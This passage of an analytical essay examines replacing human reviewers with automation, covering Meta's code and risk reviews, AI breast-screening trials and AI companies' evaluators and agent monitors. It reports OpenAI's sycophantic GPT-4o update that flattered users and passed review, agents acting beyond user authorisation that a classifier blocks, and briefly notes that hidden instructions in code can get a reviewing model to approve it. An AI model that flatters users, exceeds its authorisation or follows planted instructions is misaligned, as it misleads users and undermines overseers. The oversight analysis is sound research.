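Adams and colleagues name several benefits of review besides finding faults. They say that authors keep higher standards when colleagues will examine their work, and that engineers rely on review to coordinate changes. A duty register based on their description might look like this:

| Duty | Who depends on it | Arrangement under RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Users; on-call engineers | Risk score, language model and automatic checks |
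| Encouraging authors to take care | Whoever maintains the code later | Human authors must take part in on-call work |
| Coordinating changes | Other teams that use the code | People still review changes that require additional reviewers |
| Rejecting bad automated changes | RADAR, whose 60-day records include the rejections | People can object before an automated change lands |
| Spreading knowledge of the code | Colleagues who will have to repair or extend it | None described |

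RADAR therefore depends on the reviewers it partly replaces. A runbook qualifies because reviewers have rejected few of its changes, but once it qualifies, fewer people read them. A low rejection rate may then mean only that few changes were reviewed. Meta could keep the rate informative by continuing to send reviewers a random sample of each runbook's changes.

The paper discusses the last duty, knowledge transfer, in a single paragraph. It calls the trade-off between efficiency and knowledge "currently favorable" based on a network analysis, but gives neither the method nor any figures. It explains the result by saying that the changes RADAR handles differ in kind from those people usually review. This is plausible, since a programmer probably learns little from reviewing yet another deletion of unused code. The paper also warns that the balance may shift as RADAR handles more of Meta's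 changes.

An invented example shows how it might shift. Suppose that a team has ten possible reviewers, and each change to a file goes to one of them at random. If the file changes 60 times a year, nearly all ten will see it at least once. If RADAR takes over 60% of the changes, about nine will still see it:

10 × (1 − 0.9²⁴) ≈ 9.2

For a file that changes 20 times a year, the same policy cuts the expected number of people from 8.8 to 5.7. Automation may therefore cause little loss of knowledge about busy code but much more about code that people rarely change, where few engineers would know what to do in an emergency.

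Seeing a file is also a poor measure of understanding it. Meta could test whether human review helps engineers understand code by randomly assigning whole areas of code to RADAR or to human review for a year. Randomising single changes would not work, because an engineer who reads half the changes to an area learns something about the rest. At the end of the year, researchers could plant a fault in a test copy of each area, time how long engineers who did not write the code take to find it, and ask them to explain a recent change. If the two groups did about equally well, the trade-off would be favourable for the kinds of change that RADAR handled that year.

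### Other evidence on knowledge transfer

Bird, who had earlier studied code review at Microsoft with Bacchelli, co-wrote *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The study of a large software company combined 24 interviews with a survey of 2,590 developers. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed since AI-assisted programming, 62% agreed that it felt less like mentoring and 19% disagreed. Half agreed that it was less useful for learning new ways to program, and 28% disagreed. One interviewee described being "just a pass through back to these LLMs", because developers passed the interviewee's review comments straight to their AI tools.

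Developers were more evenly divided on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up with the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. A team might therefore lose the teaching between colleagues but still use review to follow changes to its product. These answers rely on developers' memories and concern AI-written code as well as AI reviewers, so they cannot show how automated review alone affects developers' knowledge.

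People and AI reviewers also leave different kinds of comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 4% to 6% of human reviewers' comments passed on knowledge, for example by pointing to existing code that the author could follow. Comments aimed at understanding a change made up 31% of the total when a person had written the code, but 17% when an AI agent had. AI reviewers concentrated on defects and improvements, and referred authors to other material less often than people did. As in Bacchelli and Bird's study, these counts leave out in-person conversations.

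Programmers can also learn from AI. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) compared pairs of human programmers with programmers using an AI assistant, and found knowledge transfer in both. But what a programmer learns from an assistant does not automatically reach the colleague who will be on call next month.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a theory from blog posts and online discussions by people who work with software. One hypothesis they propose for testing is that careful review increases shared ownership and knowledge of code, while automated review undermines both. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) also names the loss of knowledge sharing as a risk, and suggests designing AI review so that it sometimes prompts two people to talk. Neither paper tests whether a team with automated review ends up knowing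 less about its code.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, after several outages of its shopping site and app, Amazon reportedly decided to add human review. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff in an email that availability "has not been good recently". *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described the rule as already in force.

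Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements are false. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Fortune (2026) notes that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and that someone had removed a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. The public evidence doesn't show whether Amazon wanted to hide an embarrassing cause or somebody was correcting an error.

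Amazon has confirmed a different rule, which requires peer review for access to live systems. It introduced the rule after an earlier incident at its cloud computing business, in which its AI coding tool Kiro played a part. The review covers who can operate a system and does not require anyone to read code line by line.

Even if the reported sign-off rule existed, it would show only what Amazon's managers thought might help. The rule could soon have left senior engineers with review queues like Meta's. If those engineers came from outside the code author's team, it would also have resembled the external approvals that were not associated with fewer failures in DORA's surveys.

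The wiki incident also illustrates informal duties. A colleague who knew the page was out of date could have warned the engineer, but an AI reviewer relying on the same page might well have approved the mistake. A company that replaces conversations between colleagues with written guidance needs someone to keep that guidance current.

### The case for ending line-by-line review

Companies and software projects already disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid human review, while the Debian project, which makes a free operating system, requires it for every change.

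*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review ordinary changes. It would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person. An AI agent other than the one that wrote the code would review everything else and ask for help when unsure.

Monperrus argues partly from time, citing research that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their hours on review. If the amount of code tripled and they read all of it with the same care, review would take roughly 30–45% of their working week. They are more likely to skim, in which case review would still cause delays and interruptions but involve little real checking.

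Some evidence suggests that many human reviews of AI agents' code have already become closer to a formality. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell over the period. Reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned that the agents' code was usually sound.

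Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied is also somewhat reassuring. Human review became much less common there, but the share of changes that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This evidence covers the whole company, not just changes selected as safe. But He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects, incidents and effects on how easy the code is to maintain.

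Monperrus also argues that agents can spread knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague, by explaining each change and updating the documentation when it is merged. He concedes that companies may lose the informal conversations that carry unwritten knowledge and team culture, and recommends pair programming and mentoring instead. Both would need specific people responsible for them and time set aside, but developers might learn more from them than from a hurried review comment.

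### The case against

An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. Monperrus recognises this risk and proposes using several different models, but a company would still have to test whether the models fail independently, for example with Ghanem's comparison of real and planted errors. An attacker can also get a reviewing model to approve code by hiding instructions in it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this.

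A second objection is that code can work and still do the wrong thing. A reviewing agent can check whether a change matches its description, but someone has to know whether the company needs what it describes. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said they now spend more effort checking that changes address the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Monperrus would handle such questions in design documents and separate design reviews. However, more of the surveyed developers agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less before submitting code. On teams where this happens, ending code review could remove the last point where anyone questions the design.

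The most serious objection is that the people Monperrus wants to keep for difficult cases need to understand the system, and many of them learned it by reading ordinary changes. Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which shallow reviews leave programmers understanding the code less well, which makes their later reviews worse. Bainbridge warned of much the same problem in automated factories. The loss of understanding might not appear in revert or incident rates for years, because it would matter most when the agents failed and somebody had to repair the system without them.

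None of this requires people to read every line. Reviewers learn little from changes they approve without thinking, and AI reviewers will probably find a growing share of the faults that people used to catch. A company in Meta's position could let automation land low-risk changes but give engineers time to read a random sample of the code they may have to repair. At 15,000 landings a day, a 2% sample would be 300 changes. Like the insurer's weekly sample of drafts, this sample would keep people in practice and test the automation.

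## Replacing the second reader in breast screening

Meta's figures could not show the effect of ending human review, because Meta chose which changes went without it. Swedish researchers avoided this problem in breast screening by randomly assigning more than 100,000 women either to the usual two readers or to a system in which software decided whether one or two radiologists would read the images.

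### Double reading

Screening programmes regularly invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret these images, find cancer in only about five or six of every 1,000 women, and a small tumour is easy to overlook among hundreds of normal images. European programmes therefore use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

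The second reading is not always independent. In Germany, two radiologists read separately, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist. In the Swedish region that ran the trial, the second reader can see the first reader's decision. British practice varies, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*. A second reader who knows the first reader's decision is much like the nurses whose colleagues told them the dose before they checked it.

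### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 172 opted out. After a radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each examination to one of the two groups. The radiologists knew which group each examination was in, but the women and the radiographers did not.

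In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the images before switching on the program's marks, which showed suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or more. The researchers told them to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the warning was obviously false.

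The researchers checked safety after about 80,000 women, and could have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to three cancers per 1,000. The rates at that point were 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, so the trial continued. The table shows the final results.

| Result | AI group | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
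| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women recalled who did not have cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. Second readings fell by roughly 92%, and only about 4,200 women in the AI group had a second reader. The total fell less because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram in that group and the total includes readings at meetings.

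Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives. But finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due.

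*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, and the AI group met it because the upper limit of 1.18 was below 1.20. In a group of this size, a 20% increase would mean about 19 extra interval cancers.

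Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as fewer missed cancers. The count was lower by 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial is good evidence that the new arrangement does not miss many more cancers, but it only weakly supports the claim that it misses fewer.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, did rise significantly:

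338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without AI

About two-thirds of this rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and about a third from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would also rise if the software found more harmless tumours. Hernström and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results on this point. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and each group had only three low-grade cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts. If the software mainly found dangerous cancers earlier, the next screening round should find fewer in the AI group.

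MASAI also removed most second readers at the same time as it gave the remaining reader a risk score and marks on the images. Removing the second readers might have caused 20 cancers to be missed while the software helped find 96 more, or it might have caused none to be missed while the software helped find 76 more. Either would produce the observed difference, so a hospital that used the scores to cut second readings but did not show radiologists the marks could get a worse result.

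The remaining reader's judgement still mattered a great deal. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the software placed in the highest-risk group. If they had recalled all of them, there would have been many more false positives.

### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger and covered more varied clinics, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The study involved 119 radiologists and used mammography machines from five manufacturers, compared with 16 radiologists and one manufacturer in MASAI.

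Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, so the study did not test removing the second reader. Each radiologist chose whether to use a viewer with AI for each examination. This viewer labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal". If a radiologist was about to clear a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, the viewer showed a warning and prompted the radiologist to look again. These warnings led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers.

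After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the AI viewer and 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were similar. The study adds evidence from outside a single Swedish hospital that AI can help readers find more cancers.

It also uncovered an informal duty that the researchers had not expected. Radiologists mark suspicious areas as they read, and their colleagues use these marks at the consensus meeting. The AI viewer and the radiologists' old viewer did not share marks reliably. This was one reason some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their old viewer for the rest. They were free to use the AI on difficult cases but avoided it to make the meeting easier for their colleagues.

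This could have invalidated the comparison, because examinations with cancer were more likely to end up in the group without AI. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to examinations that a given pair of readers was about equally likely to read with or without AI, and little weight to those where the choice was almost certain. Before this adjustment the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the reported difference depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues tested it in several ways and found no sign of remaining bias, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

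In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. MASAI removed second readings mainly from low-risk examinations, which are probably quick to read, so its 44% fall in readings may have saved less than 44% of radiologists' reading time.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI labelled normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in those examinations, and the women who had them would have received a false all-clear.

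### Screening programmes in 2026

Many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. The UK National Screening Committee, however, does not recommend AI for the National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, as a researcher explains in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. In Britain, two specialists still have to check each woman's images.

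The NHS is testing whether to change this. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that recruitment had begun in Cambridge for EDITH, a trial of nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arrangements that each centre will use on different, randomly assigned clinic days:

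- Two people read the images, as now.
- One person reads the images and AI acts as the second reader.
- AI scores the images first, and one or two people read them depending on the score.

People will settle disagreements and make the final decisions. The researchers will look for at least one more cancer detected per 1,000 women and accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, so the NHS will not have the full results for several years.

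In earlier British research, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past images from 50,000 women to study AI as the second reader, including what happened after disagreements (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). Digital Health reports that a reader and the AI needed a third expert more often than two human readers did. In a test on current cases in London, the software's recall rate at first exceeded the target, according to MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*. It remained higher after the researchers adjusted their criteria.

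### What else the second reader does

A second reader's formal duty is to help decide which women to recall. The table lists four other duties that the reader may perform and what the three studies measure about each. The last duty is partly formal in programmes that require independent readings.

| Duty | MASAI | PRAIM | EDITH (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training new radiologists | Nothing | Nothing | Compares readers by experience, but has no outcome for training |
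| Giving colleagues feedback through disagreement | Number of meetings | Number of meetings | Number of disagreements that go to a third reader or panel |
| Covering absence | Software failures, but not staff absences | Nothing | Software failures, but not staff absences |
| Supplying independent judgements for checking the software | Nothing directly, though interval cancers provide a later check | Cancers in examinations that the software had labelled normal | A separate accuracy test on past images |

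**Training.** A beginner can read real mammograms safely if an experienced colleague also reads them. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, so a beginner in the AI group could have read only the 8% of examinations that had two readers. A programme that adopts this arrangement permanently needs another way to give beginners practice on ordinary mammograms.

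However, a beginner might see cancer in a larger share of the remaining readings. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group had a score of 10, so two people read those mammograms. If that share held for the whole trial, about 11 in every 1,000 individual readings in the AI group were of a woman whose cancer was found at screening, compared with five in the other group. But the beginner would usually see these cancers with a warning attached, and might learn less about spotting cancer without help.

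Britain will need new readers soon. The Royal College of Radiologists told LBC that it expects over 20% of breast radiologists to retire by 2030 (*NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*).

Double reading gives radiologists feedback. If one clears a mammogram and a colleague finds a tumour in it, the first can learn from the mistake within days. A lone reader can only refer cases that already seem doubtful, so no colleague is there to object if the reader confidently overlooks a tumour. The number of consensus meetings hardly changed in MASAI, but that doesn't show that this feedback survived. The software's marks may prompt a second look, but neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested whether readers learned from them.

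**Absence.** Two readers can cover for each other when one is ill, although a clinic that insists on double reading will then build up a queue. With AI, people also have to cover for the software. Transpara gave no score for 368 examinations in MASAI's AI group, which then went through standard double reading. EDITH will likewise use two human readers when the AI can't read an image. This works for occasional failures. If the software stopped for a week, a clinic that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would face about 79% more readings:

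109,692 / 61,248 ≈ 1.79

MASAI's readers could not check the software independently, because they saw its risk score first. The researchers hoped the score would make readers more alert to high-risk images and less likely to recall low-risk women. PRAIM ran the software on every examination but showed the results only to radiologists who used the AI viewer. It could therefore count the cancers in the group read without AI whose examinations the software had labelled normal, and there were 25.

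Programmes will need such checks repeatedly because suppliers update their software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that Transpara's newer version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI used. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% for version 2.1 and 45.0% for version 1.7. A programme that tested the update only on cancers its readers had found would have seen an improvement without learning that the software was no better at flagging cancers they had missed.

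Sending a random sample of low-risk mammograms to an independent second reader would help, but the sample must be large because cancers are rare. If a second reader would find one missed cancer in every 2,000 such mammograms, they would find none in a sample of 1,000 about 61% of the time. Programmes could also test each new version of the software on old images from women who later developed cancer.

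### What randomising women can settle

MASAI is good evidence about the formal duty for one version of one program, used by mostly experienced readers in one Swedish region. Because the women were randomly assigned, differences in their health are unlikely to explain the result, and two years of follow-up revealed many of the cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed.

The same design could not show how losing second readers affects the radiologists themselves. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so the same people worked in both groups and brought anything they learned from double reading to the AI sessions. If working with AI weakened their unaided reading, it could have lowered detection in the other group and made the AI look better. The colonoscopy studies suggest this is possible but do not establish it.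 EDITH has the same limitation, because every centre will use all three arrangements.

To measure the effect on training, researchers would have to assign each centre to one arrangement for several years. They could then ask radiologists who had joined since the change to read the same set of old mammograms without AI. If 30 centres each trained three new readers, the comparison would involve only 90 people, however many women they had screened. With 45 readers in each group, the study would probably miss a small loss of skill. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, of about 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance if readers at the same centre tend to perform alike.

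## Retiring human evaluators and risk reviewers in AI companies

A cancer that screening misses is usually diagnosed later, so the MASAI researchers could count interval cancers. AI companies have no comparable record of what their reviewers miss. Many faults in a model are hard to define, and a company may recognise one only after users complain.

Four groups of people do this kind of review, and software is taking over part of the work of each.

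| Role | Formal duty | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Score a model's answers, or choose the better of two | Another model, acting as judge |
| Expert testers | Try a new model before release and report problems | Automated evaluations and trials on a small share of users |
| Product risk reviewers | Decide whether a new feature could harm people or break the law | A questionnaire and an AI decision |
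| Users of AI agents | Approve the agent's actions one at a time | A classifier, which is a model that allows or blocks each action |

Raters still do a lot of work. Contractors held 133 million chats with Anthropic's models in about eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even at one minute each, those chats would take 2.2 million hours, so a company would understandably want a machine to do some of the work.

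### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and separate safety evaluations. Expert testers talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users.

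OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, but nothing in the release process tested for it. The company weighed the good results against a few testers' unease and decided to release the new version.

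By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

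The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating as one of the measures in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to please people in the short term would do well.

The testers had noticed a fault that nobody had defined a test for. Noticing such faults is an informal duty in most review teams, since a job description can list only the faults that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI had partly formalized this duty by using the testers' sessions, which its staff called "vibe checks", to catch what the other tests might miss. But it had not said how much weight a tester's unease should carry when the figures were good.

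It is easy to overrate the testers in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often they thought a model felt off when nothing was wrong. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault that the automated tests miss, and that testers express unease about 80% of those updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

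With these invented figures, the update is still probably fine, so cancelling it would be an overreaction. But a 17% chance of a problem is a good reason to delay it for a week and find out what the testers have noticed.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the evidence is only a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. The new tests should catch sycophancy, but finding a fault that nobody has thought of would still depend on the testers.

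### Correcting a model judge with human labels

Many chatbot evaluations use a second model to judge whether each answer is good enough. This model can grade far more answers than people can, but its mistakes affect the average score. A company can estimate that effect by asking people to label a random sample of the same answers.

Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The score that people would give to all the answers equals the judge's score for all of them, plus the average difference between people's labels and the judge's. Nobody knows that difference for every answer, but the sample provides an estimate:

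corrected score = judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

Suppose a judge passes 92% of 50,000 answers. People label 500 of these without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agree with it on 454. Only the judge passed 33 of the others, and only the human passed 13. The corrected score is

0.92 + (13 − 33) / 500 = 0.88

The margin of error depends on how much the differences vary. Each is −1, 0 or 1, and their average is −0.04, so the 95% margin is

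1.96 × √((46/500 − 0.04²) / 500) ≈ 0.026

The company can therefore report 88%, give or take 2.6 percentage points. The judge's own figure of 92% is outside that range.

This judge adds surprisingly little. If the company had used only the 500 human labels, the margin would have been about 2.8 points. The judge's 50,000 verdicts reduce the margin about as much as roughly 80 more human labels would. A more accurate judge would help more. If it had disagreed with people on 22 answers instead of 46, with the same average difference, the margin would have been 1.8 points. People would have to label nearly 1,250 answers to match that without a judge.

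A company may prefer to quote the agreement rate, which is a respectable 91%. But a judge that passed every answer without reading it would have agreed with people on 88%. A table of all four outcomes is more informative. If the judge passed 92% of the sample, as it did of the whole set, the outcomes are:

| | People passed | People failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 427 | 33 |
| Judge failed | 13 | 27 |

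People marked 60 answers as failing, and the judge caught 27 of them (45%). A company that relied on this judge to stop bad answers would miss more than half of them.

### When the sample ages

The four-point correction applies only to one version of the chatbot, one version of the judge and one mix of questions. Suppose the company updates the chatbot, the judge passes 95% of the new answers, and nobody labels a new sample. With the old correction, the company reports 91%, an improvement of three points. But if the gap between the judge and people has grown from four points to 12, the true figure is 83%, five points worse than before. The margin of 2.6 points doesn't include this error, because it covers only chance in the choice of the original 500 answers.

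The gap is likely to grow if developers train the chatbot on the judge's scores or use those scores to choose between versions. If two versions are equally good, developers will pick the one whose faults the judge tends to miss.

A sample can also become outdated when users change what they ask. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A sample of mostly programming questions would be a poor test of how well a judge scores answers to someone whose marriage is ending.

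The company should therefore label a new random sample whenever the chatbot, the judge or the mix of questions changes. At three minutes an answer, 500 labels take 25 hours. A sample of 100 takes five hours, but if the gap is 12 points, the margin of error would be around seven points, too wide to measure the gap well. The rating form should also have room for comments, because raters who can only choose "pass" or "fail" can't report that an answer felt slightly off.

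### Approval prompts for AI agents

The corrected score is calculated as if human labels were always right, but people are sometimes the worse judges. Anthropic found an example in Claude Code, its tool that lets an AI agent write and run software. Users normally had to approve each command the agent wanted to run, but in auto mode a classifier decides instead.

Users approved 97% of the prompts to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, but the company also suspected that many people were clicking without reading, which would make the review a formality. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. As with the nurses who asked for an optional second check, people seem to review more carefully when they have a real decision to make.

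Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier and the testers agreed on just 247 commands, or 23%. Both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. If Anthropic had used the testers' labels to correct the classifier's block rate, it would have got

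0.89 + (6 − 800) / 1,053 ≈ 0.136

Every command was dangerous, so this correction would have replaced a good figure with the testers' poor one. A company that wants to correct a model judge needs labels from people who have time to read and a reason to care about the answer.

Agreement was much higher in an earlier test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user had authorised. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The classifier blocked 83% of them. The actions and the versions of the classifier may have differed between the two tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But together with OpenAI's experience in 2025, when the expert testers were closer to the truth than the automated evaluations, they suggest that no single agreement rate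 describes how well models judge, because agreement depends on the task and on how carefully the people were looking.

Even when users approve almost every prompt, the refusals can still be valuable. In the experiment, the testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and each is worth examining for what the classifier overlooked. In ordinary use, a 3% refusal rate means 30,000 refusals per million prompts. Some may prevent damage, and others may just be how users tell the agent that it has misunderstood the job. An experiment with obviously dangerous commands could not measure that second use. Before removing the prompts, a developer could run the classifier on a random sample of refused actions, count how many it would have allowed, and ask the users why they refused.

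User refusals also provide test cases for the classifier. Anthropic needs more of these cases, because with only 52 actions, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. But users will refuse fewer actions once the classifier makes nearly all the decisions.

These results are Anthropic's own, and the company benefits when customers let its agents work longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a deleted database would not have hurt them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

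People at the company now see only a tiny part of what its agents do. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions, and a second system sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Like the copy desk's six corrections, these counts do not show how many dangerous actions the monitors missed.

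### Meta's product risk reviews

Before Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp gained a new feature, Meta's product risk reviewers considered whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Until 2025, people did nearly all of this work, and a feature could not reach users without their approval.

Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, citing internal documents obtained by NPR, the American public radio network. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team would decide whether to request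 a human review.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human expertise for novel and complex issues, and audited the system's decisions. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automated systems could reduce duplicated effort but needed human checks.

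Whether the automated decisions are low-risk depends on who or what sorts them. RADAR, Meta's system for approving code, calculates a risk score for each change, but the product system relies on a team's answers to a questionnaire, and a team can't report a risk it hasn't thought of. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises".

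A small error in the sorting could matter a great deal at Meta's scale. Suppose Meta carries out 20,000 reviews a year, the system decides 18,000 of them, and one in 200 of those involves a seriously risky feature. Then 90 such features a year would launch without a reviewer seeing them. An audit of a random 5% of the automated decisions would include four or five of the 90, which might be enough to show that the sorting was faulty but would not stop the other 85 or so from launching.

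In October 2025, about half a year after it began rolling out the new process, Meta cut risk reviewer jobs, saying automation had reduced the need for some roles. Half a year is a short trial, since a regulator might take years to investigate a badly designed privacy setting.

Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, gave the company's account of the result that March in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Protti wrote that AI was now at the core of the programme. It filled in documents, found the relevant requirements and looked for problems while engineers were still writing the code. Manual processes were to be the fallback, and experts would concentrate on novel and high-impact cases.

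It is better to find a problem during development than the week before a launch, when the team has strong reasons to argue. But one weakness of the arrangement is that an expert who receives a form already filled in by software starts from the software's output, much like a nurse who checks a dose just after a colleague has told her the answer. Meta could measure this effect by giving some experts a blank form and others a completed one for the same product, then comparing the risks they find.

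Meta is also automating content moderation, a separate job in which reviewers check what users post. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI was doing half of this work and would do more by the end of the year. By November, employees were warning that the tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that layoffs had cut some teams by half or more (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more violations.

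Both sides could be right. Suppose human moderators made 900 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 100 in smaller ones. If AI cut the 900 to 675 but raised the 100 to 195, the total would fall 13%, from 1,000 to 870, while mistakes in the smaller languages nearly doubled. A company that reported only the total might not notice until somebody who read those languages complained, and the moderators who could have done so might already have left.

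### Duties owed to a regulator

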